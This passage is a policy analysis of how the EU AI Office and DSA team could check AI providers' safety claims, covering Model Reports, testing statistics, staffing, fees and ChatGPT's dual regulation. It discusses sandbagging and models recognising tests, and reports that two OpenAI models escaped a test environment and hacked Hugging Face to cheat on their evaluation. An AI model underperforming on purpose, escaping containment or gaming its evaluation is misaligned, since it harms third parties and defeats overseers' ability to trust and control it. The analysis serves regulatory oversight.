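The evidence is mixed on whether fear of American retaliation has influenced the Commission's enforcement. Both fines over risk assessments were against Chinese-owned marketplaces, and the case against Meta, an American company, took more than twice as long as AliExpress's to reach preliminary findings. But the Commission has also fined X, whose owner, Elon Musk, is prominent in American politics, and it issued its findings on addictive design against TikTok, which has Chinese links, and Meta within months of each other. The differences between cases may also reflect how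 hard they are to prove, since it is easier to show that chargers are unsafe than that a system for catching scammers is inadequate.

With so few cases, these explanations are hard to tell apart. Meta is American, it faces several investigations at once, and its case involves evidence that is difficult to gather. Any one of these facts could explain the 31 months. The Commission does not publish how many people worked on a case, how long a firm took to answer questions, or how long a finished draft waited for approval. Those three figures would settle most of the argument, because outsiders currently can't tell whether a case was delayed by a lack of staff or by a wait for a commissioner's approval.

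Limited capacity probably explains a substantial part of the time the Commission took to reach preliminary findings, but less of the time it took after that. The record gives reason to suspect that politics played a part, but little firm evidence that it did.

Amazon would be a better test than Meta. BEUC thinks it has the same weaknesses as its Chinese competitors, and investigators can buy a charger from Amazon as easily as from Temu. They also now have a larger team and an earlier decision to use as a model. If a case about Amazon's risk assessment took much longer than 19 months, it would be hard to attribute the delay to the evidence or the newness of the law.

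## Checking an AI provider's own analysis

If an AI provider claims in a Model Report that its new model adds little to the danger of cyber attacks, the AI Office can have someone try to attack a computer with the model's help. This is a more direct check than the DSA enforcement team could make on most of what Temu wrote. The law gives the Office ample power to run such tests, but by a rough estimate it has enough staff to check about nine such claims a year, and it does not seem to have announced any test under its new powers.

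### What the provider has to hand over

Every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety chapter has to analyse four risks, including cyber offence, however harmless it thinks its model is. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's reprint of the text, defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A model could do this by making attacks much easier for people with little skill, or by making skilled attackers much more effective. A provider that claims its model adds little to this risk therefore needs evidence about what attackers could already do without it.

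The provider has to define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. After testing the model, the provider explains in the Model Report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin remains, and which foreseeable changes would undermine its reasoning. It might say, for example, that its conclusion would no longer hold if someone connected the model to better hacking software.

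The Model Report also has to contain the evidence, which gives an official plenty to look for:

| What the provider must include | What an official could look for |
|---|---|
| The reasons for accepting the risk, with the safety margin | A margin too small for such uncertain tests |
| All relevant results, with the tasks and the scoring | Tasks much easier or harder than real attacks |
| How the testers elicited the model's abilities | Too few attempts, or missing tools |
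| At least five random samples from each relevant test | Failures due to software faults or refusals |
| Any available reports by outside evaluators | Outsiders who had less time or access than the company's staff |

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to show the most it can do in a test. The Code requires a provider's testers to be at least as good at this as the attackers they are worried about, and to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

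If a software fault had spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would miss it 59 percent of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), while 30 samples would miss it about 4 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any result the provider's argument depends on.

The provider has to send the Office its Model Report, usually unredacted, by the time it puts the model on the market. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The Office will therefore rarely finish checking a claim before customers start using the model. For its most capable models, the provider has to update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, and sooner if a serious incident or a better testing method casts doubt on the report's conclusions.

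These requirements are much more specific than the DSA's, and an official could quickly reject a Model Report that relied on general information about the industry. Companies that have not signed the Code can present their evidence differently, so the Office may have to ask them for details that signatories send automatically.

### When an outsider has to test the model

Under the Code, the provider must also have a qualified, independent evaluator test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The provider can claim it only if it foresees no new ways for the model to cause harm and the model doesn't score noticeably higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. The most advanced models will rarely qualify, because they usually score higher than their predecessors. The exception mainly helps with smaller and cheaper models.

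The other exception covers providers that look for a qualified evaluator early enough and fail to find one. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as looking. The provider then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could become a loophole, because very few people are qualified to test these models, as Christoph points out. It is also not yet clear who counts as qualified. In summer 2026, a year after publishing the Code, the European Commission was still selecting experts for a workshop on how independent and skilled outside evaluators should be.

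According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft of the Code named the AI Office as one of the bodies that might test a model before its release. The final chapter spares the Office a queue of urgent tests that 40 people could hardly have managed, but it does so by letting the provider choose its own evaluator. The Code requires the evaluator to be financially independent of the provider and the provider to explain its choice.

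Outsiders can also check the model after its release. Unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The provider may not retaliate against them for what they publish, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. If companies are generous about who gets access, these evaluators could serve the AI Office as consumer groups that test products from online marketplaces serve DSA enforcement.

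### From a question to an order

Suppose an official reads the Model Report and suspects that the testers gave up too easily. The AI Office would probably start with a conversation. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical compliance dialogues with providers are "a first tool of choice", and the Office may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. If the official were still unconvinced, the case could go through these steps:

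1. The Office sends a request for information under Article 91. It might ask for the records of every test run, the software the model could use and the number of attempts.
2. It can hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the company's internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
3. After consulting the board of member state representatives, it can evaluate the model under Article 92.
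4. The Commission adopts a decision on access, which tells the provider what to open up, how and by when.
5. If the evaluation raises serious enough concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require measures under Article 93 or accept binding commitments from the provider.

The European Commission can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 92 gives an alert from the scientific panel as a particular reason to investigate a systemic risk but doesn't require one, although Christoph describes such an investigation as depending on it. The Office could therefore test a model for dangerous hacking skills without waiting for the panel or for an unsatisfactory answer from the provider.

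The Commission adopted the detailed rules for evaluations on 20 July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The institute had broadly welcomed the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

Under these rules, the European Commission can set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of its access, which stops a provider from formally granting access but making the model too slow to test. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. This goes well beyond what a customer can do, and it could reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden. But a regulator that held a copy of an advanced model would be an obvious target for thieves, so the Office would do better to run most tests on the provider's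 own servers.

Fines follow a separate procedure. The Commission sends preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can ask for more time, and its lawyers and technical experts are entitled to study the file, so the procedure may not be quicker than under the DSA, where the Commission took 10 and 13 months to get from preliminary findings to its two decisions on risk assessments. The rules also set no deadline for finishing an evaluation.

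The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. A provider therefore cannot escape a fine for a poor analysis by replacing the model.

### Who would run the tests

The AI safety unit probably has 20 to 40 technical staff, and the Office has some experience with this kind of test. In 2025, it and two other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). An evaluation under Article 92 would be harder because the network's members were cooperating, whereas the company would have a reason to dispute the result.

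The Commission has also hired contractors. Its 2025 tender for technical assistance on AI safety was worth 9.08 million euros and was divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four lots cover the four risks named in the Code, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and a fifth covers sociotechnical risks. The sixth provides software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents.

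The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists similar tasks for the five risk lots. Contractors hold workshops on how harm might happen, adapt existing tests and develop new ones for the Commission's private use. Privacy matters because a provider that knew the questions could train its model to give reassuring answers. The Commission can also order red-teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model, so it would be the most direct check on a claim that a model "adds little".

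Contractors also brief the Office regularly on new models and testing methods. These briefings partly address a complaint from the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter. In a statement reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that urgent deadlines left nobody at the Office responsible for following developments in frontier AI.

At least two lots have gone to well-qualified groups. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN work with SecureBio and SaferAI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do red-teaming on manipulation as a subcontractor. The consultancy Technopolis leads the work on sociotechnical risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s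 AI Office* (2026). Both contracts last about three years. The cyber offence lot matters most for the claim in this example, but its winner does not seem to have announced the award.

Spread evenly over three years, the tender is worth about 3 million euros a year, or 300,000 for each of ten providers. In 2025, the DSA enforcement team spent at most 4.5 million euros on outside analysis of platforms' risks, or roughly 240,000 for each firm. The AI Office is slightly better off on this measure, but advanced models are probably more expensive to test, and some of the tender money will go on workshops and software.

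The budget for cyber offence looks small. According to the forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, the CBRN lot was worth 1.8 million euros. If the rest was split equally among the other five lots, the cyber lot would be worth about 1.5 million, or half a million a year. That would pay for three specialists at the Commission's average staff costs, and probably fewer at a consultancy's rates.

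The Commission can also appoint independent experts for a particular evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, through ordinary procurement or from the scientific panel, and it may keep a standing list to avoid a new search each time. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, so the Commission can decide how strict to be.

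Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of staff. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the Office needs computers only for the test environment, such as a simulated network that the model tries to break into, and the tender covers some of that. Costs would rise if the Office ran the model itself or trained it further. The rules do not specify who pays when a test uses a lot of the provider's computing time.

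### What fifty failures prove

In a hypothetical example, a provider gives its model a realistic hacking task 50 times. The model fails every time, and the provider concludes that the risk is low.

If the runs are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The highest success rate that still fits the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

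(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Fifty failures are therefore still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 6 percent. If the model failed in 300 out of 300 runs, the limit would fall to about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same results.

Attackers can try again, so at a success rate of 6 percent, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 1 percent, 300 attempts would give the same chance. How much this matters depends on the target. A bank may notice the first few failures and block the attacker, but someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program can fail repeatedly without anybody knowing.

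The limit also applies only to the task the provider tested. If the 50 runs were five attempts at each of ten tasks, the model could still succeed up to 45 percent of the time on any one of them. An official who saw only the total of 50 failures would be far too reassured.

The AI Office could find all of these problems by reading the Model Report carefully and doing some arithmetic. Poor elicitation is harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator working for the Office gives the same model standard hacking tools, clearer instructions and more time, and the model succeeds in 30 of 300 runs, or 10 percent. The provider's results were genuine, and the 6 percent limit was correct for its own set-up. But real attackers would have those tools too, so the provider could not use its result to show that the model adds little, even if it had done another thousand runs without the tools.

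If the Office's testers also fail, the claim becomes more credible, but only to the extent that they are as good as real attackers. The most serious consequence of a shortage of expertise is that a regulator with weak testers will tend to confirm what companies already claim, perhaps without realising it.

### How many claims the Office could check

Suppose that one thorough check takes three people eight weeks, or 24 person-weeks. If the Office has 20 specialists who can each spend a quarter of a 44-week working year on testing, it has 220 person-weeks available:

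20 × 44 × 0.25 = 220, and 220 ÷ 24 ≈ 9 checks a year

Eight weeks is a guess, but a reasonable one. The Code suggests giving a provider's own testers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. The Office would also need to arrange access, learn how an unfamiliar model works, and write up its results well enough to withstand a legal challenge. The answer changes a lot with the number of specialists and the time they have free:

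| Specialists | Share of the year free for testing | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | One quarter | 9 |
| 20 | One half | 18 |
| 40 | One quarter | 18 |
| 50 | One half | 46 |

The last row shows roughly what might result if the Commission took the advice of the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and 200 people to work on the AI Act as a whole. The table assumes that half of the safety unit would be testers.

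If ten providers each submitted two new or updated Model Reports a year, with one main claim for each of four specified risks, they would make 80 main claims. Nine checks would cover about 11 percent of them. That may still be useful, because the Office could check almost every provider once a year without announcing in advance which claim it would choose, giving companies a reason to take care over all of them. The Office could also concentrate on claims that looked suspicious in the reports, and repeat checks should take less time once it has built the tests.

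But nine checks would leave few staff free for unexpected work. An incident like this summer's break-in at Hugging Face could occupy several specialists for months. The number of models may also grow quickly. The drafters assumed that the special duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers but warned that hundreds of models could cross the law's computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or exempts less advanced models, the Office will need many more people or have to ignore most of the models it supervises.

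### How models compare with platforms

The AI Office's biggest advantage over the DSA enforcement team, which cannot rerun an election, is that it can give a model the same task again, change one condition and see what difference that makes. The Office can also use one good hacking test on every provider's model, which spreads the cost and makes it easier to notice when one company's results look implausibly low.

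Models change quickly, however. If a provider replaces its best model every six months, the result of an eight-week check that starts on release day applies to the latest model for about four months. If the Office first spends eight weeks on questions, consultation and an access decision, that falls to about ten weeks. Once the next model is out, the provider can argue that it has improved its methods, as Temu did with its risk assessment.

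Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models can suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it has recognised the test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

This is a bigger problem for claims about loss of control than for the claim about cyber attacks. If a model breaks into a test network, it is able to do so, even if it knew it was being tested. Only a failure is ambiguous, because the model may have underperformed on purpose. A model can also notice a test without changing its behaviour, so its suspicion does not by itself make a result wrong.

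To deal with this, the Office can make tests more realistic, read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, or use its access to the model's internal state to look for signs of deliberate failure. Switching off the provider's logging also helps, because it makes it harder for the company to prepare its next model for the Office's tests. All of these methods need specialists who know the latest research, and none is fully reliable yet. DSA investigators don't face quite the same problem when they buy a charger to test, although a platform could in principle treat a suspected test account differently.

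A regulator with good testers can probably check models for cyber attack risks more easily than it can check platforms. This advantage is much smaller for loss-of-control risks, and may disappear as models get better at recognising tests.

### What the Office has done so far

For the first year, the AI Office worked through informal talks. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach then as very cooperative. The tone became more formal on 24 August 2026, when the Office sent its first requests for information. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, which supports Forkast's figure. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

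The Office sent the requests after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but it also wrote to many companies that had no known incident, which suggests that it also wanted a general picture of who complies. The best-documented follow-up is the set of questions it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn about models that had breached containment. The Commission has not said publicly whether any company's answers to the August requests were inadequate.

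Anthropic's Mythos showed how weak the Office's position was before August. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had access and soon published its findings, while the AI Office could not yet demand access. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but this was much less useful than a completed test. For about four months, the EU therefore depended on Anthropic's goodwill and other people's results to judge a model that might threaten its own networks.

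Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand access to models on the EU market. It does not seem to have announced any such demand, for Mythos or any other model. Some of this restraint is reasonable, since the AI Office prefers to ask questions first and the detailed rules are only four months old. It would be more worrying if the Office still had not tested a model by the end of 2027.

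According to Stan, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to cheat on their own evaluation.

An incident like this is better evidence of hacking ability than most tests, because the target was real and not built for the model to attack. A provider could hardly keep claiming that the models involved added little to cyber attacks. Under the Code, a serious incident is one of the reasons for updating a Model Report.

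Critics say that Brussels learned of the break-in from a company blog. Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI, have promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. A company could publish a blog post on the second day, report the breach by the fifth, and still meet that deadline, so the blog post does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But five days is a long time when software is attacking other companies' computers, and a regulator that first learns of an attack from a blog can do little to help.

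The AI Act may also not cover testing before release, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are on the market. If the models that attacked Hugging Face were in that category, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to them. Stan describes one of the two as a flagship model, and the argument would be much weaker for any model that customers could already use.

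Others read the law more broadly. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The rules on interim measures give this view some support, because they allow the Commission to keep a model off the market in an emergency. But the Commission first needs preliminary evidence of an infringement, so some legal duty must already apply to the model. One such duty requires a provider to notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. It is less clear that the duty to control systemic risks also applies that early.

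Signatories of the Code have promised to manage these risks throughout, including during development before release. But the Office probably cannot fine a provider for breaking a promise in a voluntary code if the Act itself does not apply. Once the provider releases the model, the Office can ask what happened during testing and demand access to check the answer. The exemption therefore mostly delays scrutiny rather than preventing it, but a company like Hugging Face may already have been harmed by the time the Office can investigate.

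## Fees, a separate agency or joint teams

The AI Office could check more than about nine claims a year if it hired more specialists. People who think organisation matters more than headcount would focus instead on who pays for supervision, who carries it out and how well the two teams work together. DSA enforcement suggests that a fee on AI providers would mainly help the Office buy tests from outside, and that a separate agency would bring years of disruption. Closer links between the teams would be cheap and could start now. None of these changes would speed up hiring much.

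### How platforms pay for their own supervision

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how the DSA fee works:

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost next year, including staff, IT, studies and outside experts.
2. It deducts any surplus from the last completed year, or adds any deficit.
3. It divides the total by the number of designated services, then adjusts each share for the service's number of EU users and the days it was designated that year.
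4. It caps each provider's bill at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income in the previous financial year. The other providers cover whatever the cap leaves unpaid.
5. It tells each provider the provisional amount, considers any objections and collects the money by the end of the year.

The bill for 2027 is 42.9 million euros after the 2025 surplus is deducted. According to the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026), there were 25 designated services in June 2026, so the average share is about 1.7 million euros per service. At that share, a company with one service would reach its cap if its annual profit were below about 3.4 billion euros (1.7 million ÷ 0.0005). A company that makes a loss pays nothing.

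The AI Act has no real equivalent to the DSA's supervisory fee. Bruegel notes that the Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to pay fees, and only lets member states decide whether to charge larger providers for things like access to regulatory sandboxes. The closest thing is the AI Office's new right to recover its costs from operators of AI systems that break the rules. The Office receives that money after a violation, so it cannot rely on it when planning staff.

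### Would a fee help the AI Office?

The DSA fee formula would need changes to suit AI companies. A team of 160 supervisors would cost about 26 million euros a year, or 2.6 million for each of ten providers. Any provider with a profit below 5.2 billion euros would pay less than that, and its competitors would make up the difference. If OpenAI and Anthropic both reported a loss, for example, companies such as Google and Amazon would pay for supervising them. These companies could afford it, but they could reasonably object to paying for their competitors' supervision.

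User numbers are also a poor guide to how much work a model creates. A model that a few thousand security researchers use may need more testing than a chatbot with 100 million users. Charging for each Model Report would match fees more closely to the workload, but it would give providers a reason to submit fewer reports.

The best argument for a fee is that it secures funding. The money the DSA team left unspent in 2025 reduces a later bill for the platforms, but not the team's budget. The AI Office depends on the general EU budget and has no such protection.

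However, the Commission did not fill its DSA posts on time even with secure funding, and a fee would not change the selection procedure, the pay scales or the citizenship rule. The Commission's estimate for 2027 includes 155,000 euros for the administrative costs of recruitment, less than 0.3 percent of the total. Part of that amount is for staff at the EU's delegation in the United States.

A fee would do more for outside testing than for hiring staff, because contractors can start without going through EU recruitment. The DSA team's budget for 2027 includes 3.5 million euros for external experts and 5.5 million for training, cooperation agreements and contracts to monitor compliance. The AI Office's safety tender provides only about 3 million a year.

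Suppose a fee doubled that. A thorough check that takes 24 person-weeks would cost about 90,000 euros at the DSA team's average staff cost, and perhaps 180,000 from a consultancy:

3,000,000 ÷ 180,000 ≈ 17 extra checks a year

Seventeen checks would be nearly twice the nine that the Office could probably manage with its own staff. But officials would still have to write the instructions, arrange access and judge the results. If this took three weeks of a specialist's time per check, the 17 checks would use 51 of the roughly 220 person-weeks that the Office might have for testing. The Office could still complete many more checks than it could alone, provided that good contractors were available. However, it would still lack staff who could run the tests, and lawmakers would first have to amend the AI Act.

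### Bruegel's case for a DSA agency

Bruegel wants an independent DSA agency, mainly as a defence against political pressure. It would follow the model of AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, which will directly supervise 40 large financial groups. The DSA agency would request information, inspect platforms, decide on breaches and impose fines. The Commission could still designate platforms and would have the final say on the broad principles for judging their precautions.

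Bruegel cites research suggesting that independent regulators are more likely than governments to employ people with the necessary technical skills, which is another argument for a separate agency. But that research compares regulators in general, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the Commission moved an existing team into a new body.

The agency would probably not be much bigger than the team the Commission already plans. AMLA expects to employ slightly more than 400 people, about ten for each group it supervises, and half of them will supervise directly. Using this as a rough guide, Bruegel estimates that a DSA agency would need 200 to 250 people for 21 services. There are now 28 services, including ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which were added on the same day, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. At ten people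 per service, the agency would need 280 people, compared with the Commission's target of 270 full-time equivalents.

Bruegel does not discuss pay. EU agencies normally hire under the same staff rules as the Commission, so a separate agency would very likely keep the same pay scales and citizenship requirement. Its location could help, because an agency in Paris or Amsterdam would be closer to Europe's AI specialists than one in Brussels. But governments compete to host EU agencies and might choose a city for other reasons.

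### What the move would cost

Bruegel would form the agency from the DSA team in DG CNECT and from ECAT, and add seconded national staff to its supervisory teams. The EU did something similar when it moved experts from the Joint Research Centre to Finland to start the European Chemicals Agency. Moving existing specialists preserves more expertise than starting from nothing, though some may not want to go.

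The timetable is a bigger problem. Lawmakers would first have to amend the DSA, and Bruegel expects the agency to take three to four years to set up. If they agreed the amendment by the end of 2027, the agency would be ready at the end of 2030 or 2031. Until then, the Commission staff running investigations would also have to prepare the move. The Temu and AliExpress cases took 19 and 28 months, so the Commission would almost certainly have to hand over some cases unfinished. Bruegel suggests that turning the existing board of national regulators into an agency might be quicker, but this would mean radically restructuring the board.

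The Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 court ruling, also prevents the Commission from handing broad discretion to an outside body. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed this in 2014 and now allows some discretion under objective criteria that courts can review. Document requests and inspections meet that condition fairly easily. Deciding whether a platform has done enough about a risk requires the most expertise, but it is among the hardest tasks to transfer because it is harder to reduce to such criteria. Bruegel accepts that this judgement may be partly subjective.

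### Why Bruegel would leave the AI Act where it is

Bruegel thinks the legal risk is fairly low for the AI Act, which it describes as mainly a product regulation. It objects because the rules keep changing and the Commission needs its experts to rewrite them. The first proposal, in April 2021, did not cover general-purpose models, and lawmakers added rules for them only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

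This is a good argument about lawmaking, but for enforcement it partly supports the opposite conclusion. Specialists can't check Model Reports while they are working on legislative proposals. An agency with no policy work could keep its specialists on supervision, which would be valuable for a safety unit of about 40. But the unit has only just been through the upheaval of starting enforcement, and another reorganisation could easily take more time than it saved.

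Bruegel does not rule out an AI agency later. Article 112 of the AI Act requires an assessment in 2029 of how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs an agency to fix any shortcomings. By then there will be three years of enforcement by the Office to assess.

Moving only the DSA team would also separate it from the AI Office. Bruegel itself makes a similar argument against an agency for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. It warns that separation would make investigations harder to coordinate and could lead to a company being charged twice for the same infringement. Both risks would apply to a company that answers to the DSA team and the AI Office, as OpenAI now does.

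### ChatGPT as a service and as a model

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The main DSA duties will therefore apply from January 2027. OpenAI will have to give vetted researchers access to internal data, in addition to completing the usual risk assessment and audit (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). It must already give the AI Office a separate risk analysis of the underlying models.

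Legal scholars have not settled how far the designation reaches. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can send users to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is. Tech Policy Press suggests that the chat function might count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its assessment even if the Commission never designates the function separately. The full decision was still unpublished in early September, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT*.

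On a plain reading of the two laws, the main risks divide roughly like this:

| Risk | DSA (the service) | AI Act (the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon or a cyber attack | Possibly, as illegal content or a threat to public security | Yes |
| Loss of control over the model | Probably not | Yes |
| Misleading answers before an election | Yes | Only if they amount to harmful manipulation |
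| News publishers losing readers to ChatGPT's summaries | Yes, as a risk to media pluralism | Probably not |
| Harm from advertising in ChatGPT | Yes | Probably not |
| A teenager's dependence on the chatbot | Yes, if the chat function is covered | Probably not |

The two teams are most likely to duplicate work on elections. One would ask whether ChatGPT gives voters false information, the other would ask whether the model behind it can manipulate people, and OpenAI might use the same tests to answer both. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*, OpenAI may need to coordinate its model tests, safeguards and paperwork across the two laws.

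They are most likely to miss the risk to teenagers. The Next Web argues that a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is not a systemic risk under the AI Act and is now not clearly a search risk under the DSA. That is probably too pessimistic, because the DSA expressly covers minors and mental well-being, and the Commission has already pursued Meta over addictive design. But OpenAI could argue that the dependence comes from chatting, not searching, and the DSA team would need to win that argument before it could order changes.

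A similar gap has already caused trouble at X. Bruegel points out that X's August 2025 risk assessment did not mention that people might use Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of children. In early January 2026, sexualised images flooded the network. Someone who had tested Grok might have spotted the omission more easily than someone who read only the assessment and had to think of the risk unprompted.

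### Böswald's linked assessments

Lena-Maria Böswald's paper for interface, *Different risks, different rules? The case of ChatGPT under the DSA and the AI Act* (2026), proposes that the teams link their assessments and use a shared risk matrix. Such a matrix would list each risk once and show which team leads on it, like the table above. It would be most useful for risks that neither team would otherwise take on, because someone would have to assign each one to a team.

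Several documents could serve both teams. A Model Report shows how the model behaved in tests and how hard the testers tried to get around its safeguards, so it would help the DSA team judge OpenAI's claims about them. The DSA risk assessment should describe how people use ChatGPT, which would help the AI Office design realistic tests. The yearly DSA audit would give the Office an outside opinion that the AI Act does not require.

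Researchers could also help both teams. Tech Policy Press reports that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to request similar data about ChatGPT. The AI Office could learn a good deal from their findings, even though the research would cover the service and not the model alone.

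OpenAI might, for example, tell the DSA team that ChatGPT poses little risk to elections because its model refuses 95 percent of requests for propaganda. The DSA team could check whether the figure matches the one in the Model Report. The AI safety unit could then repeat the test with web search switched on, since a model that refuses to write propaganda might still quote it from a website. If refusals fell to 60 percent, OpenAI's figure would be accurate for the model but misleading about the service, which neither team would be likely to discover alone.

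Linked assessments could also save OpenAI some work. *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA* (Karathanasis, 2025) recommends a "once only" principle so that companies don't report the same thing twice. This makes sense for test results and technical descriptions, but extending it to the risk analysis would be a mistake, because a safe model can still be part of a badly designed service.

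Such links matter more because a recital presumes that models embedded in a very large platform comply with the AI Act. OpenAI could try to rely on that presumption now that ChatGPT is a designated service, but it does not apply where significant risks fall outside the DSA. To find those risks, the AI Office would need to know what the DSA assessment covers.

### How closely the teams already work together

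Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the DSA team and the AI Office share staff, tools or cases. They are in the same directorate-general, so they very likely talk to each other, and they need no formal agreement to do so. The DSA team's 2027 budget covers work with ECAT, national authorities and supranational bodies, but the Commission's description does not name the AI Office.

In February 2026, the board of national DSA regulators called for co-ordinated action on the risks of AI chatbots, according to MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say* (2026). After the designation, Il Sole 24 Ore asked in *The EU’s move* how the Commission would develop new expertise and methods for a hybrid service like ChatGPT. The quickest way would be to borrow them from the AI safety unit.

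Funding limits how freely the teams can share staff. A data scientist whose salary comes from the platforms' fees cannot spend half the week on Model Reports unless another budget pays for that half. Sharing work on ChatGPT is easier. Testing how its model behaves inside the service is arguably DSA work, so the fees could pay for some tests that would also be useful to the AI Office.

Confidentiality is a fairly small obstacle to sharing information between the DSA and AI Act teams. Article 84 of the DSA and Article 78 of the AI Act both require officials to protect companies' secrets, but both teams belong to the Commission, so the rules mainly restrict what they tell outsiders. Using a shared document as evidence is harder. A formal request for information has to state its legal basis and purpose, and a company could object if a document it supplied under one law were used in a case under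 the other. It would be safer for the second team to request the document again, which takes some time but much less than discovering the problem independently. If the DSA team moved to a separate agency, even informal sharing would probably need new legal rules.

A small liaison group would be enough to start with. Five people would cost about 820,000 euros a year at the average cost of DSA staff. They could keep the matrix up to date, compare what a company tells each team and arrange joint tests. An obvious early case is OpenAI's first DSA risk assessment, due around January 2027. If the public version takes as long to appear as the first platforms' did, outsiders will not see it until about spring 2028. Until then, only Commission staff could compare it with the Model Reports.

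A joint team would help prevent missed risks and duplicated work, but it would draw on the same few specialists. If three of the AI safety unit's testers spent eight weeks on ChatGPT and elections, the unit would have to give up one of the nine or so checks it could otherwise make that year.
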